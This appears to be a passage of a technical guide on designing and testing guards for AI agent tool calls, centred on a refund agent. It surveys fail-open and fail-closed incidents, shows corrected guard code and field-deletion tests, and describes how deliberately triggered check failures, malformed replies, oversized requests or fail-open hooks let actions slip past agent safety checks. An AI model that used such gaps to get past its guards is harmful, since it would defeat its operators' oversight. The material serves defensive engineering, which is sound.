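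Service Control is the core program in the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud's programming interfaces (APIs) is authorized and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Each region runs its own copy, with its own database of policies. Google's incident report, which a customer republished in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how all the copies failed together:

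1. On 29 May, Google added code for some extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran, because it needed a kind of policy change that nobody had made yet.
2. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds.
3. The new code read the blank fields, followed a null pointer (a reference to nothing) and crashed. It had no error handling for this, so Service Control went into a crash loop in every region.

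Customers received status 503, "service unavailable". Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had used an off switch to disable the new code everywhere, and the smaller regions began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the policy database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Backlogs affected several products for up to an hour longer, according to Google's preliminary report, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

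Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down its status page, and some customers had no warning because their monitoring ran on Google Cloud. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, resources already running largely kept serving, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or recovering them. The outage also affected access controls at other companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had trouble with its Access login service.

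Google's guard failed closed by accident, just as the refund guard had failed open. Nobody at Google had decided that a blank quota field should stop every request. Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails. It also promised to copy policy data gradually, which would have exposed the blank fields before they reached every region.

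### Quota checks and authorization checks

Failing open suits a quota check. If the check is down for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance, and Google can deal with that afterwards. Google's engineers effectively failed open during the outage when they bypassed the faulty check. This carries some risk because quotas also protect shared systems from overload, but a brief overrun is usually better than a worldwide outage.

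Failing open does not suit an authorization check. An hour without one could let strangers read or delete customers' data, and Google couldn't undo that by correcting a bill. The incident report doesn't say whether the promise to fail open covers authorization. The promise to isolate the checks is more useful, because the authorization check can then keep running when the quota check crashes, and each can have its own default.

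Cloudflare had a similar outage on 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. The firewall's code skipped the test rules as intended, then tried to read their results from an object that didn't exist. The error affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. During that time, the firewall blocked nearly all requests to the affected sites, including legitimate ones. Cloudflare then promised "fail-open" error handling, with customers of some services able to choose between failing open and failing closed.

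Safety filters for language models fall between these cases. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February a configuration change disrupted the filtering service behind all Gemini models, and customers in US regions and on the global endpoint received more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Under Azure OpenAI's default, which completes requests unfiltered when the filter is unavailable, they would still have received answers. That might be acceptable for a tool that summarises meeting notes, but a shop that relies on the filter to protect its refund agent would probably prefer the errors.

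### Developers locked out by their own guards

Failing closed can also disrupt work on one person's computer. jsolly's *Agent Shell hard-locks* (2026), a Cursor user's report, describes a hook that checked shell commands and had `failClosed` set to true. Cursor sometimes failed to start the hook because of an internal fault, and treated the failure as a refusal. The agent could still edit files and call MCP tools, but it couldn't run a shell command until the user reloaded the window or the fault cleared by itself. One window's log recorded the error 163 times.

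The same errors affected every type of hook, and the script ran normally at other times, so the script was not at fault. The user kept `failClosed` on because "the guard is the point". Cursor's staff agreed and later fixed the causes of the errors, but said that Cursor still treats its own failure to start a hook as a refusal. The user had asked Cursor to retry or report a recoverable error, which would reduce the disruption without letting an unchecked command run.

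Other developers reject such interruptions. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes Cursor hooks that send prompts and responses to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hooks let the text through on every error path. The stated reason is that "security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate," and that blocking a developer's work over infrastructure problems is unacceptable.

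That reason applies when a scanning service is down for ten minutes, but the hooks also allow everything if their configuration file is missing or invalid, and that won't clear up by itself. A developer who mistypes a setting could work for months without any scanning. The hooks also use a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service after repeated failures. While the breaker is open, the hooks let text through without trying to scan it.

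### Kubernetes, Envoy and DefenseClaw

Infrastructure software often gives the operator an explicit setting for what happens when a check itself fails. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, can consult an outside service, called an admission webhook, before it creates or changes something. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the webhook returns an unrecognised error or exceeds its time limit (10 seconds by default). `Ignore` lets the request continue, and `Fail` rejects it.

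Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default changed from `Ignore` in v1beta1 of the webhook interface to `Fail` in v1, and that Kubernetes stopped serving v1beta1 in release 1.22. A team that omitted the setting and changed only the version number would therefore have switched from failing open to failing closed.

Outshift, a Cisco development group, warns that under `Fail`, one failed webhook request can stop Kubernetes' own components from starting, and that this can spread until the whole cluster fails. It advises operators to exempt the area where those components run. Gatekeeper, the Kubernetes add-on from the makers of Open Policy Agent (OPA), goes further and uses `Ignore` by default. OPA's *Failing Closed* says that a later audit should find any invalid resources that got in meanwhile. An audit works well for a badly configured program, which someone can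 delete, but it would be less useful to a shop that had already paid out $2,400.

A sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation uses both settings. One webhook checks ordinary changes and is set to `Ignore`. Another checks changes to access permissions and is set to `Fail`, but it exempts users who hold an emergency permission called "breakglass". An operator can thus fail closed where a mistake would be serious and still let those users change access permissions when the webhook is down.

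Envoy, a program that sits in front of other services and forwards traffic to them, can ask an outside authorization service about each request. If that service is unavailable, Envoy lets the request through only if its `failure_mode_allow` setting is true. Envoy's *External Authorization* lists a default time limit of 200 milliseconds for the service to reply. That is long enough to check a simple rule but far too short for the model-based evaluations in Matsuzaki's demonstration. With the default time limit and `failure_mode_allow` set to true, an evaluation that slow would never block a request.

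Envoy counts the requests it lets through this way. *External Authentication* describes a similar setting in Higress, another gateway, that can also add a header to each of these requests. The refund service could read that header and refuse large unchecked refunds.

DefenseClaw, Cisco's guard for coding agents, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. Its hooks ask a local gateway for each decision, and Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* sets out what they do when they don't get one:

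| What the hook gets from the gateway | Default | Setting that blocks the action instead |
|---|---|---|
| Status 4xx, malformed JSON or a reply with no `action` field | Allows the action | `hook_fail_mode: closed` |
| No connection, a network error or status 5xx | Allows the action | `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY=1` |

Cisco reasons that an unreachable gateway is often just restarting, and that disabling a developer's tools is worse than a brief gap in coverage. A nonsensical reply, however, suggests a misconfiguration that the operator should know about. Cisco still recommends allowing the action in both cases on laptops and build machines. It recommends blocking on bad replies for strict production systems, and on both kinds of failure only for regulated services shared by several customers. The misconfiguration argument seems to apply equally to laptops, where a bad reply could otherwise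 go unnoticed for a long time.

An older setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, defaults to "closed", but the hook scripts don't read it. An operator who checks it would believe that the guard fails closed, even though it fails open.

### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose the refund guard's check fails to finish, and the shop has to pay or refuse without it. Let *h* be the share of these refunds that are improper, *b* the cost of blocking a proper refund, and *c* the cost of paying an improper one. The expected cost per failed check is:

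```
Failing closed:  (1 - h) × b
Failing open:    h × c

Failing closed is cheaper when  h × c > (1 - h) × b,
which rearranges to             h > b / (b + c)
```

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 refund requests a year and the check fails on 0.1% of them, or 100. A blocked refund costs $5 because an employee has to process it by hand, and an improper refund costs $2,400.

| Share of improper refunds among the 100 | Yearly cost of failing closed | Yearly cost of failing open |
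|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $240 |
| 1 in 100 | $495 | $2,400 |

The two policies cost the same when about 0.21% of the refunds (1 in 481) are improper. A shop with a smaller share of improper refunds could save a little money by failing open. How often the check fails doesn't affect which policy is cheaper, because the failure rate multiplies both costs equally, but a more reliable check makes the difference between them smaller.

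The same formula separates a quota check from an authorization check. The costs here are again invented:

| Check | Cost of blocking a proper request | Cost of allowing an improper one | Fail closed if the improper share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | $1 | $0.10 | 91% |
| Refund limit | $5 | $2,400 | 0.21% |
| Authorization | $1 | $10,000 | 0.01% |

The calculation treats each blocked request as a separate loss, so it underestimates the cost of a long outage. Losses then grow faster than the number of blocked requests, because employees can't keep up with the manual work and customers give up. If this raised the cost of a blocked refund to $100, the threshold for the refund limit would rise to 4%. The shop could lower the threshold again by holding refunds in a queue until the guard recovers, since most customers can wait an hour for their money.

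### When someone can cause the failure

The more serious weakness is in *h*, which should be the share of improper refunds among requests whose check failed, not among all requests. The two shares are equal only if failures are equally likely for proper and improper requests. That is roughly true of a power cut, but a person who can make the check fail will do so only on requests that the guard would have refused.

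This has happened in Envoy. NVD's *CVE-2023-27488* describes a flaw in which a request with a badly encoded header made Envoy send the authorization service a message that the service couldn't decode. The service typically returned an error, and with `failure_mode_allow` set to true, Envoy let the request through. In 2023 the developers fixed this by having Envoy replace the invalid characters before sending the message. Before the fix, setting `failure_mode_allow` to false prevented the bypass. GitHub's *GHSA-gq3v-vvhj-96j6* reports another flaw with the same effect, in connections that use a different protocol feature. In both cases the operators had presumably chosen to fail open with outages in mind.

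Suppose somebody finds such a flaw in the shop's guard and uses it for 20 improper refunds, in the year when 1 in 1,000 of the other refunds is improper:

| | Accidental failures only | With 20 deliberate failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks | 100 | 120 |
| Failure rate | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Improper share among failed checks | 0.1% | 17% |
| Cost of failing closed | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of failing open | $240 | $48,240 |

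The failure rate barely changes, so an alarm on it probably wouldn't go off. Past averages don't help either, because they come from before anyone knew about the flaw, and whoever exploits it decides how many refunds to take.

Attackers can also exploit a guard that fails closed, by causing an outage. If somebody disabled the shop's refund guard for a day, about 274 refunds would need manual work, costing $1,370. A company the size of Google would pay far more. But people notice an outage quickly, and the shop can end it by repairing the guard, whereas it may never get the $48,240 back.

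### An unavailable service and an incomplete request

Every outage in this section affected valid requests. When a refund request has no amount, however, the defect is in that request alone. The shop can refuse it, tell the agent which field is missing, and keep paying other refunds. Availability is therefore a weak reason for a guard to permit incomplete requests.

A faulty caller that leaves the field out of every request is an exception, because refusing them all is itself an outage. Even so, complaints would begin immediately, and the missing field would point to the cause.

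Google's blank fields were in the guard's own policy, which every request shared. When every request shares a policy, refusing stops everyone, and permitting switches off the check for everyone. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of the company's changes after its outages, describes a better option called "fail stale", in which the system keeps using the last configuration that worked if a new one is unreadable. If no working configuration is available, the system fails open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare's engineers chose for that service.

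Falling back to an old configuration suits bot detection, Cloudflare's example. It is riskier for an access list, because the last working copy may still include someone whose access the owner has just revoked, as happened with OpenClaw's Tlon plugin. A guard that falls back to an old list should use it only for a limited time and then refuse access.

An incomplete request can look the same to the caller as an unavailable service. DefenseClaw, for example, treats a 5xx status as an unreachable gateway. If a tool call with a missing field crashed the gateway's check and produced a 5xx error, the hook would allow the call even with `hook_fail_mode` set to closed. The shop can avoid this confusion by checking for the amount before it contacts the policy service, and refusing the refund if the amount is missing.

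## Writing and testing a guard that denies on missing input

The refund guard can't reject every call that omits the amount, because ordinary requests for a full refund omit it. When the amount is missing, the guard can look up the order total, compare it with the $500 limit, and pass that total to the refund tool.

### The corrected refund guard

Suppose the original guard enforces the limit and also refuses customers whom the shop has flagged for abuse:

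```js
if (call.amount > 500 || customer.flagged) refuse(call);
else refund(call);
```

The corrected version checks the call against a closed schema, which is a list of permitted fields that excludes everything else:

```js
const isText   = v => typeof v === "string" && v !== "";
const isAmount = v => Number.isFinite(v) && v > 0;
const isFlag   = v => typeof v === "boolean";

function need(value, test, name) {
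  if (!test(value)) throw new Error(`${name} missing or invalid`);
  return value;
}

async function decide(text) {
  try {
    // 1. Parse the call and check its fields
    const call  = JSON.parse(text);
    const extra = Object.keys(call).find(k => !["orderId", "amount"].includes(k));
    if (extra !== undefined) throw new Error(`unexpected field ${extra}`);
    const orderId = need(call.orderId, isText, "orderId");

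    // 2. Fill in what the call leaves out
    const order   = await orders.get(orderId);
    const asked   = Object.hasOwn(call, "amount") ? call.amount : order.total;
    const amount  = need(asked, isAmount, "amount");
    const flagged = need(order.customer.flagged, isFlag, "flagged");

    // 3. Grant or deny
    if (amount <= 500 && flagged === false)
      return { decision: "allow", args: { orderId, amount } };
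    return { decision: "deny", reason: "above limit or flagged" };
  } catch (e) {
    // 4. Anything else is an error
    return { decision: "error", reason: e.message };
  }
}

// 5. Run the tool only on an explicit allow
const result = await decide(text);
if (result?.decision === "allow") await refund(result.args);
else refuse(result);
```

| Step | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
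| 1. Closed schema | Null, empty or malformed order numbers, and misspelled fields | The amount may still be absent or invalid |
| 2. Defaults and lookups | Guard and tool use different amounts | The lookup may fail |
| 3. Granting rule | A request proceeds because no blocking rule applied | A wrong value of the right type |
| 4. Catch all errors | A crash or failed lookup counts as permission | A lookup that never finishes |
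| 5. Explicit allow | An empty or garbled decision counts as permission | Another route to the tool that skips the guard |

Rejecting unexpected fields matters more once the guard fills in defaults. Suppose the agent tries to refund $50 of a $400 order but writes `amuont` instead of `amount`. A guard that ignored the misspelled field would find no amount, default to the order total and refund the full $400.

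The tool receives `result.args` rather than the agent's original text, so it always gets an explicit amount and doesn't need to apply its own default. If the order lookup hangs, the refund waits indefinitely, so the shop should add a time limit that triggers an error.

The guard has no memory, so an agent could refund $450 of the same order several times. It also doesn't check whether the order belongs to the customer who is asking. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guard that covers both. It keeps a history of earlier calls, and it takes facts such as ownership from the application's own records instead of the agent's text. It also treats an evaluation error as different from false:

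```
allow  =  some permit is true
          and every requirement is true
          and no forbid is true
          and no relevant part raised an error
```

The last line is what Cedar lacks. Under this rule, a `forbid` that can't read the amount stops the refund instead of dropping out.

Sankar and colleagues tested the guard on simulated customer-service tasks with five small and medium-sized models. Agents broke the policy in at least 33 calls without the guard and in none with it. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, of which 551 were invalid, a category that includes missing fields. Nearly all of the 551 were calls to tools that belonged to the customer's own device, so the count is weak evidence of how often agents omit a field.

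The guard should also give the agent a reason when it refuses a call. In the same tests, refusing without a reason lowered the share of completed tasks from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the guard also returned the violated rule and a hint, the share was 70.9%, and the number of actions that agents recovered after a refusal rose from 34 to 48. For the refund tool, "amount missing or invalid" is a suitable hint.

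### The field-deletion test

The test starts from two complete calls, one that the guard should permit and one that it should refuse. In each call, it changes one field at a time, first deleting the field, then setting it to null, to an empty value and to a value of the wrong type.

```js
for (const start of [permitted, forbidden])
  for (const field of ["orderId", "amount", "flagged"])
    for (const value of [REMOVE, null, "", wrongType[field]]) {
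      const tool = fakeRefundTool();
      await handle(change(start, field, value), tool);
      assert.equal(tool.calls, 0);
    }
```

`handle` covers the whole path from the agent's call to the tool, and `change` edits either the call or the customer record that a stand-in database returns. The test counts how many times the tool runs instead of checking the guard's decision, because a caller can ignore a correct decision. Arcjet likewise tells developers to check both the decision and its effect.

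In the next table, both calls concern a $2,400 order from a customer who isn't flagged. The permitted call is for $450 and the forbidden call is for $2,400. Each cell shows the original guard's result, then the corrected guard's.

| Starting call | Field changed | Absent | Null | Empty | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | `orderId` | runs → error | runs → error | runs → error | runs → error |
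| Permitted | `amount` | runs → deny | runs → error | runs → error | runs → error |
| Permitted | `flagged` | runs → error | runs → error | runs → error | stops → error |
| Forbidden | `orderId` | stops → error | stops → error | stops → error | stops → error |
| Forbidden | `amount` | runs → deny | runs → error | runs → error | runs → error |
| Forbidden | `flagged` | stops → error | stops → error | stops → error | stops → error |

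The original guard runs the tool in 15 of the 24 cases, and the corrected guard runs it in none. The corrected guard returns "deny" for an absent amount because it fills in $2,400, which exceeds the limit.

The forbidden call should break only one rule. If its customer were also flagged, the original guard would refuse the call for that reason even after the test deleted the amount, hiding the fault in the limit check. A guard with several rules therefore needs a separate forbidden call to test each one.

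A guard that refuses everything would also pass these 24 cases, so the test needs calls that must succeed. The complete $450 call should run the tool exactly once, and a call with no amount for an $80 order should pay $80. Recorded calls are a good source of more examples. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) replayed its rules over past conversations and found one that would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in successful runs.

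The guard's settings need the same tests. A tester should run the program with the list of approved customers deleted, then with the list empty, and check that the program still distinguishes a list that isn't configured from one that approves nobody.

### How many combinations to test

Tests that change one field at a time miss faults that occur only when two values are missing. Suppose an older version of the guard blocks a refund if `(call.amount ?? order.total) > 500`, where `??` supplies the second value when the first is absent or null. If only one value is missing, the guard still compares the other with 500. If both are missing, the comparison is false and the refund proceeds.

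A set of *n* fields has 2ⁿ possible combinations if each field can be either present or absent, and 5ⁿ if each can be valid, absent, null, empty or of the wrong type.

| Fields | One deleted | One or two deleted | All presence patterns | All five states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,576 | About 95 trillion |

Testing with up to two fields missing is enough when no fault requires three or more to be missing at once. The code usually shows whether this is true. A chain of fallbacks such as `a ?? b ?? c` fails only when all three values are missing, so the longest chain gives the number of fields to delete together. If the code is unavailable or hard to follow, a tester can often run every combination of present and missing fields. At a millisecond per check, 20 fields take about 17 minutes.

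General-purpose pairwise testing tools save time by packing many pairs of input values into each test, but this works badly for guards. A guard may refuse a call with six faulty fields because of the first, so the test doesn't show how it handles the other five. Tests of a guard work better when they change one or two fields and leave the rest valid.

### Killing, delaying and corrupting the guard

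The tests so far assume that the guard replies. If it runs as a separate service or script, a tester should also break the connection between the guard and its caller, using a call that the guard would normally permit:

| Test | How to run it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Stop the guard before a call, then again during one | The tool does not run |
| Delay | Send "allow" after the time limit | The tool does not run, even when the reply arrives |
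| Corrupt | Return an empty body, `null`, `{}`, half a JSON object and an unknown decision | The tool does not run |
| Overload | Send a request larger than the guard accepts | The tool does not run |

Arcjet's documentation gives a reason to include the last test. Its client drops some descriptive data from large requests because a request over 1 MiB "would be rejected and fail open".

Arcjet also supplies a test client that contacts no server. Because no rule runs, the client always returns ALLOW with an error. Developers can use it to find callers that check only for DENY, without causing an outage.

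A guard that relies on a model's verdict needs a separate test for each kind of corrupted reply, because each may follow a different path through the code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The check returns ALLOW on five of its six return paths, including when the model's reply is empty, when it doesn't parse and when the request fails.

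Testers should also confirm why the tool didn't run. Kosli's *rego policy*, documentation for a service that checks software releases against Rego policies, warns that two older commands exit with code 1 for both a denial and a failure. A test that checks only the exit code would pass even if the policy had never run. The newer command reports a denial as a completed evaluation and an undefined `allow` as an error. It makes a pipeline step fail on a denial only if the user adds `--assert`, so a team that switches commands should also test that a denial fails the step.

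### What symbolic analysis can prove

Cedar's validator and the Rego linter Regal check a policy's text for mistakes. Symbolic analysis instead searches for a request that the policy decides wrongly. It translates the policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

For the refund limit, let *p* mean that the amount is present, and let *a* be its value. The shop wants no refund unless *p* is true and *a* is at most 500. The solver therefore looks for a request that the guard permits and the shop doesn't want:

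```
Blocking rule:   not (p and a > 500)   and   not (p and a <= 500)
Granting rule:   (p and a <= 500)      and   not (p and a <= 500)
```

If *p* is true, the first line requires *a* to be both at most 500 and above 500, which is impossible. If *p* is false, both halves of the line are true. The only solutions are therefore requests without an amount, and the solver returns one as a counterexample. The second line contradicts itself, so it has no solution. This proves the granting rule correct for every amount, whereas test calls can check only some amounts.

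Cedar's analysis tool works this way and relies on a translator called the symbolic compiler. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the translation is sound and complete and the solver's question is always decidable, so the tool neither misses nor invents counterexamples. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) use it to keep a policy below a "ceiling", a second Cedar policy that grants the most the author would accept. The shop's ceiling would be the `permit` for refunds with a known amount of at most 500. Checking against it would catch the `forbid` that tests for the amount but still lets through a refund without one. Vatsa and colleagues also use the compiler to check whether the policy can raise a runtime error on any request of the relevant type. That should cover integer overflow, which the validator doesn't rule out.

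Both answers apply only to requests that fit the schema. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) defines this set more exactly as requests that conform to the schema and come with the user and resource data needed to evaluate them. The proof doesn't cover a request with an amount of `"$2,400"`, a missing required field or a customer record that failed to load. The first two steps of the corrected guard keep such requests from reaching the policy, so the proof and the input checks depend on each other.

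Sankar and colleagues wrote their guard in Lean and proved that it decides exactly as the policy's mathematical definition requires, including refusing on error. The proof assumes that the facts supplied to the guard are accurate and that every call with consequences passes through it. The proof doesn't establish that the shop wrote the right policy.

Analysts have also applied solvers to other policy languages, including that of AWS IAM, using a tool called Zelkova. Users should check how such a tool represents a missing value before relying on it. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) criticises an earlier analysis of XACML for giving every attribute a value of the expected type. Such an analysis could report the blocking rule as safe, because the rule's only counterexamples have no amount. For IAM, the formula must also reflect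 how each operator treats an absent key.

### Policies written by language models

Teams increasingly ask a language model to write the policy. In three studies from 2026, models often wrote code that ran but returned wrong decisions.

Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements, each with a Cedar schema, and checked the resulting policies with the symbolic compiler. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of them and Claude Opus 5 for 100%, but only about a third of the policies met every requirement. Vatsa and colleagues compared policies that GPT-6-Luna wrote, with and without feedback from the compiler, to 200 reference policies. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude translate 372 statements into Rego, either from one prompt or in a series of checked steps.

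| Study | Method | Fully correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 33.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 30.7% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna, one attempt | 66.0% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna with compiler feedback | 89.0% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Claude, one prompt | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Claude, checked steps | 50.3% |

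The studies define "correct" differently, so rows are comparable only within a study. The 15.3% figure is low mainly because the single prompt produced code for 77 of the 372 statements.

The models tended to err by granting too much access. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of those for excessive refusal. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 39.6% and 12.4%. Both models have newer versions, which may do better.

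Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn about Rego policies with no default, but all 77 policies in their sample had the correct one, which the single prompt used to generate them had requested. However, only three of the eight policies meant to deny something contained an active deny rule, and only two of the five that should have checked ownership did so. The missing deny rules are less serious than the paper suggests because these policies deny by default, but the omission becomes dangerous when someone adds a broad grant.

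In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a case closer to missing input. They had models write policies for 228 public software projects and returned any validation errors to the model for repair. In one project, the model wrote a Cedar rule for loyal customers. The rule read an optional field, years of membership, without checking that it was present, so the validator rejected it and the model added a `has` check.

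That repair was right because the rule was a `permit`. Applied to a `forbid` on large refunds, the same automatic repair would produce a rule that passes validation but does not apply when the amount is missing. Anyone who uses validator errors to guide a model should therefore add a ceiling check or the field-deletion test.

Human authors make these mistakes too. Mostofa and colleagues found that 55.7% of 3,890 Cedar statements in the projects failed validation. Validation also rejects harmless errors, so this doesn't mean that more than half fail open. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,159 defects that developers had fixed in real Rego policies and classed 81 (7%) as missing paths or unexpected input shapes. A defect counted only if a standard check or test exposed it, so the collection could have missed guards that silently permitted incomplete requests.

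One example is a Kubernetes rule that should reject a pod (a group of containers) unless it has three labels. The rule rejects a pod that lacks one label, but if the pod has no `labels` field at all, the reference to that field is undefined and the pod gets through. The fix is to read the field with `object.get`, which substitutes an empty object when the field is missing, so all three labels count as missing.

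Models can also write rules about fields that don't exist. Yu and colleagues had models turn written policies into rules for tool calls, then compared each rule with the tool's list of arguments. Six of 91 rules from a leading model read an argument that the tool doesn't take, so the value would be absent from every call. With a smaller model, 36.7% of 79 airline rules and 13.2% of 53 retail rules had structural defects of some kind. Many of those would have blocked too much, including one that stopped customers from using the tools that log them in. The comparison needs no solver or model, so any team that generates rules can run it.

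None of these studies measured how often a model-written policy permits a request because a field is missing. Researchers could measure this by running the field-deletion test on the policies they have already collected.

### Monitoring for missing decisions

Once the guard is in use, its log should distinguish "allow", "deny" and "error". The caller should write the entry, because a guard that has crashed can't record its own failure, and should add "no reply" as a fourth outcome. A useful entry names the tool, the fields that were present, the reason and the version of the policy:

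```json
{ "tool": "refund", "fields": ["orderId", "amount"], "decision": "error",
  "reason": "amount missing or invalid", "policy": "refunds-7" }
```

This entry has an amount field whose value failed the check, so an engineer can tell that the agent sent a null, empty or malformed amount. Leaving out the values keeps customers' data out of the log but makes the error harder to reproduce. Arcjet's service records the inputs that the policy read and the policy's revision, according to its *Agent guards*. Kosli can export the input and policy files from a past evaluation so a developer can rerun the decision.

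An alert on the overall error rate may miss a deliberate attack, because a few extra failures barely change the rate. But if the shop has only 100 failed checks a year, someone can read every one. A busier shop could group errors by field and customer, and alert on any new combination.

The shop should also check that every refund in its payment records matches an "allow" in the log for the same order and amount. A refund without a match means that the tool ran without the guard's permission, perhaps because a hook's matcher missed the call or another program called the tool directly. Alerts on the guard's errors would not reveal this, because the guard never ran.

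Finally, the shop can regularly send a test call that the guard must always deny, such as a refund request that omits the amount for a $2,400 order. The order should belong to a test account, so that the shop loses no money if the guard fails. The call has to take the same path as the agent's real calls, including any hooks and network connections. If the refund tool runs, the program that sent the call should switch off automatic refunds and alert an engineer.

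The expected result is "deny", because the guard should fill in $2,400 and find it above the limit. An "error" means the guard is failing closed but can't complete that check. A second routine call, for $10, should succeed, which shows that the guard isn't refusing every request. If the shop handles 100,000 refund requests a year and sends both calls every five minutes, about one real request arrives between checks.
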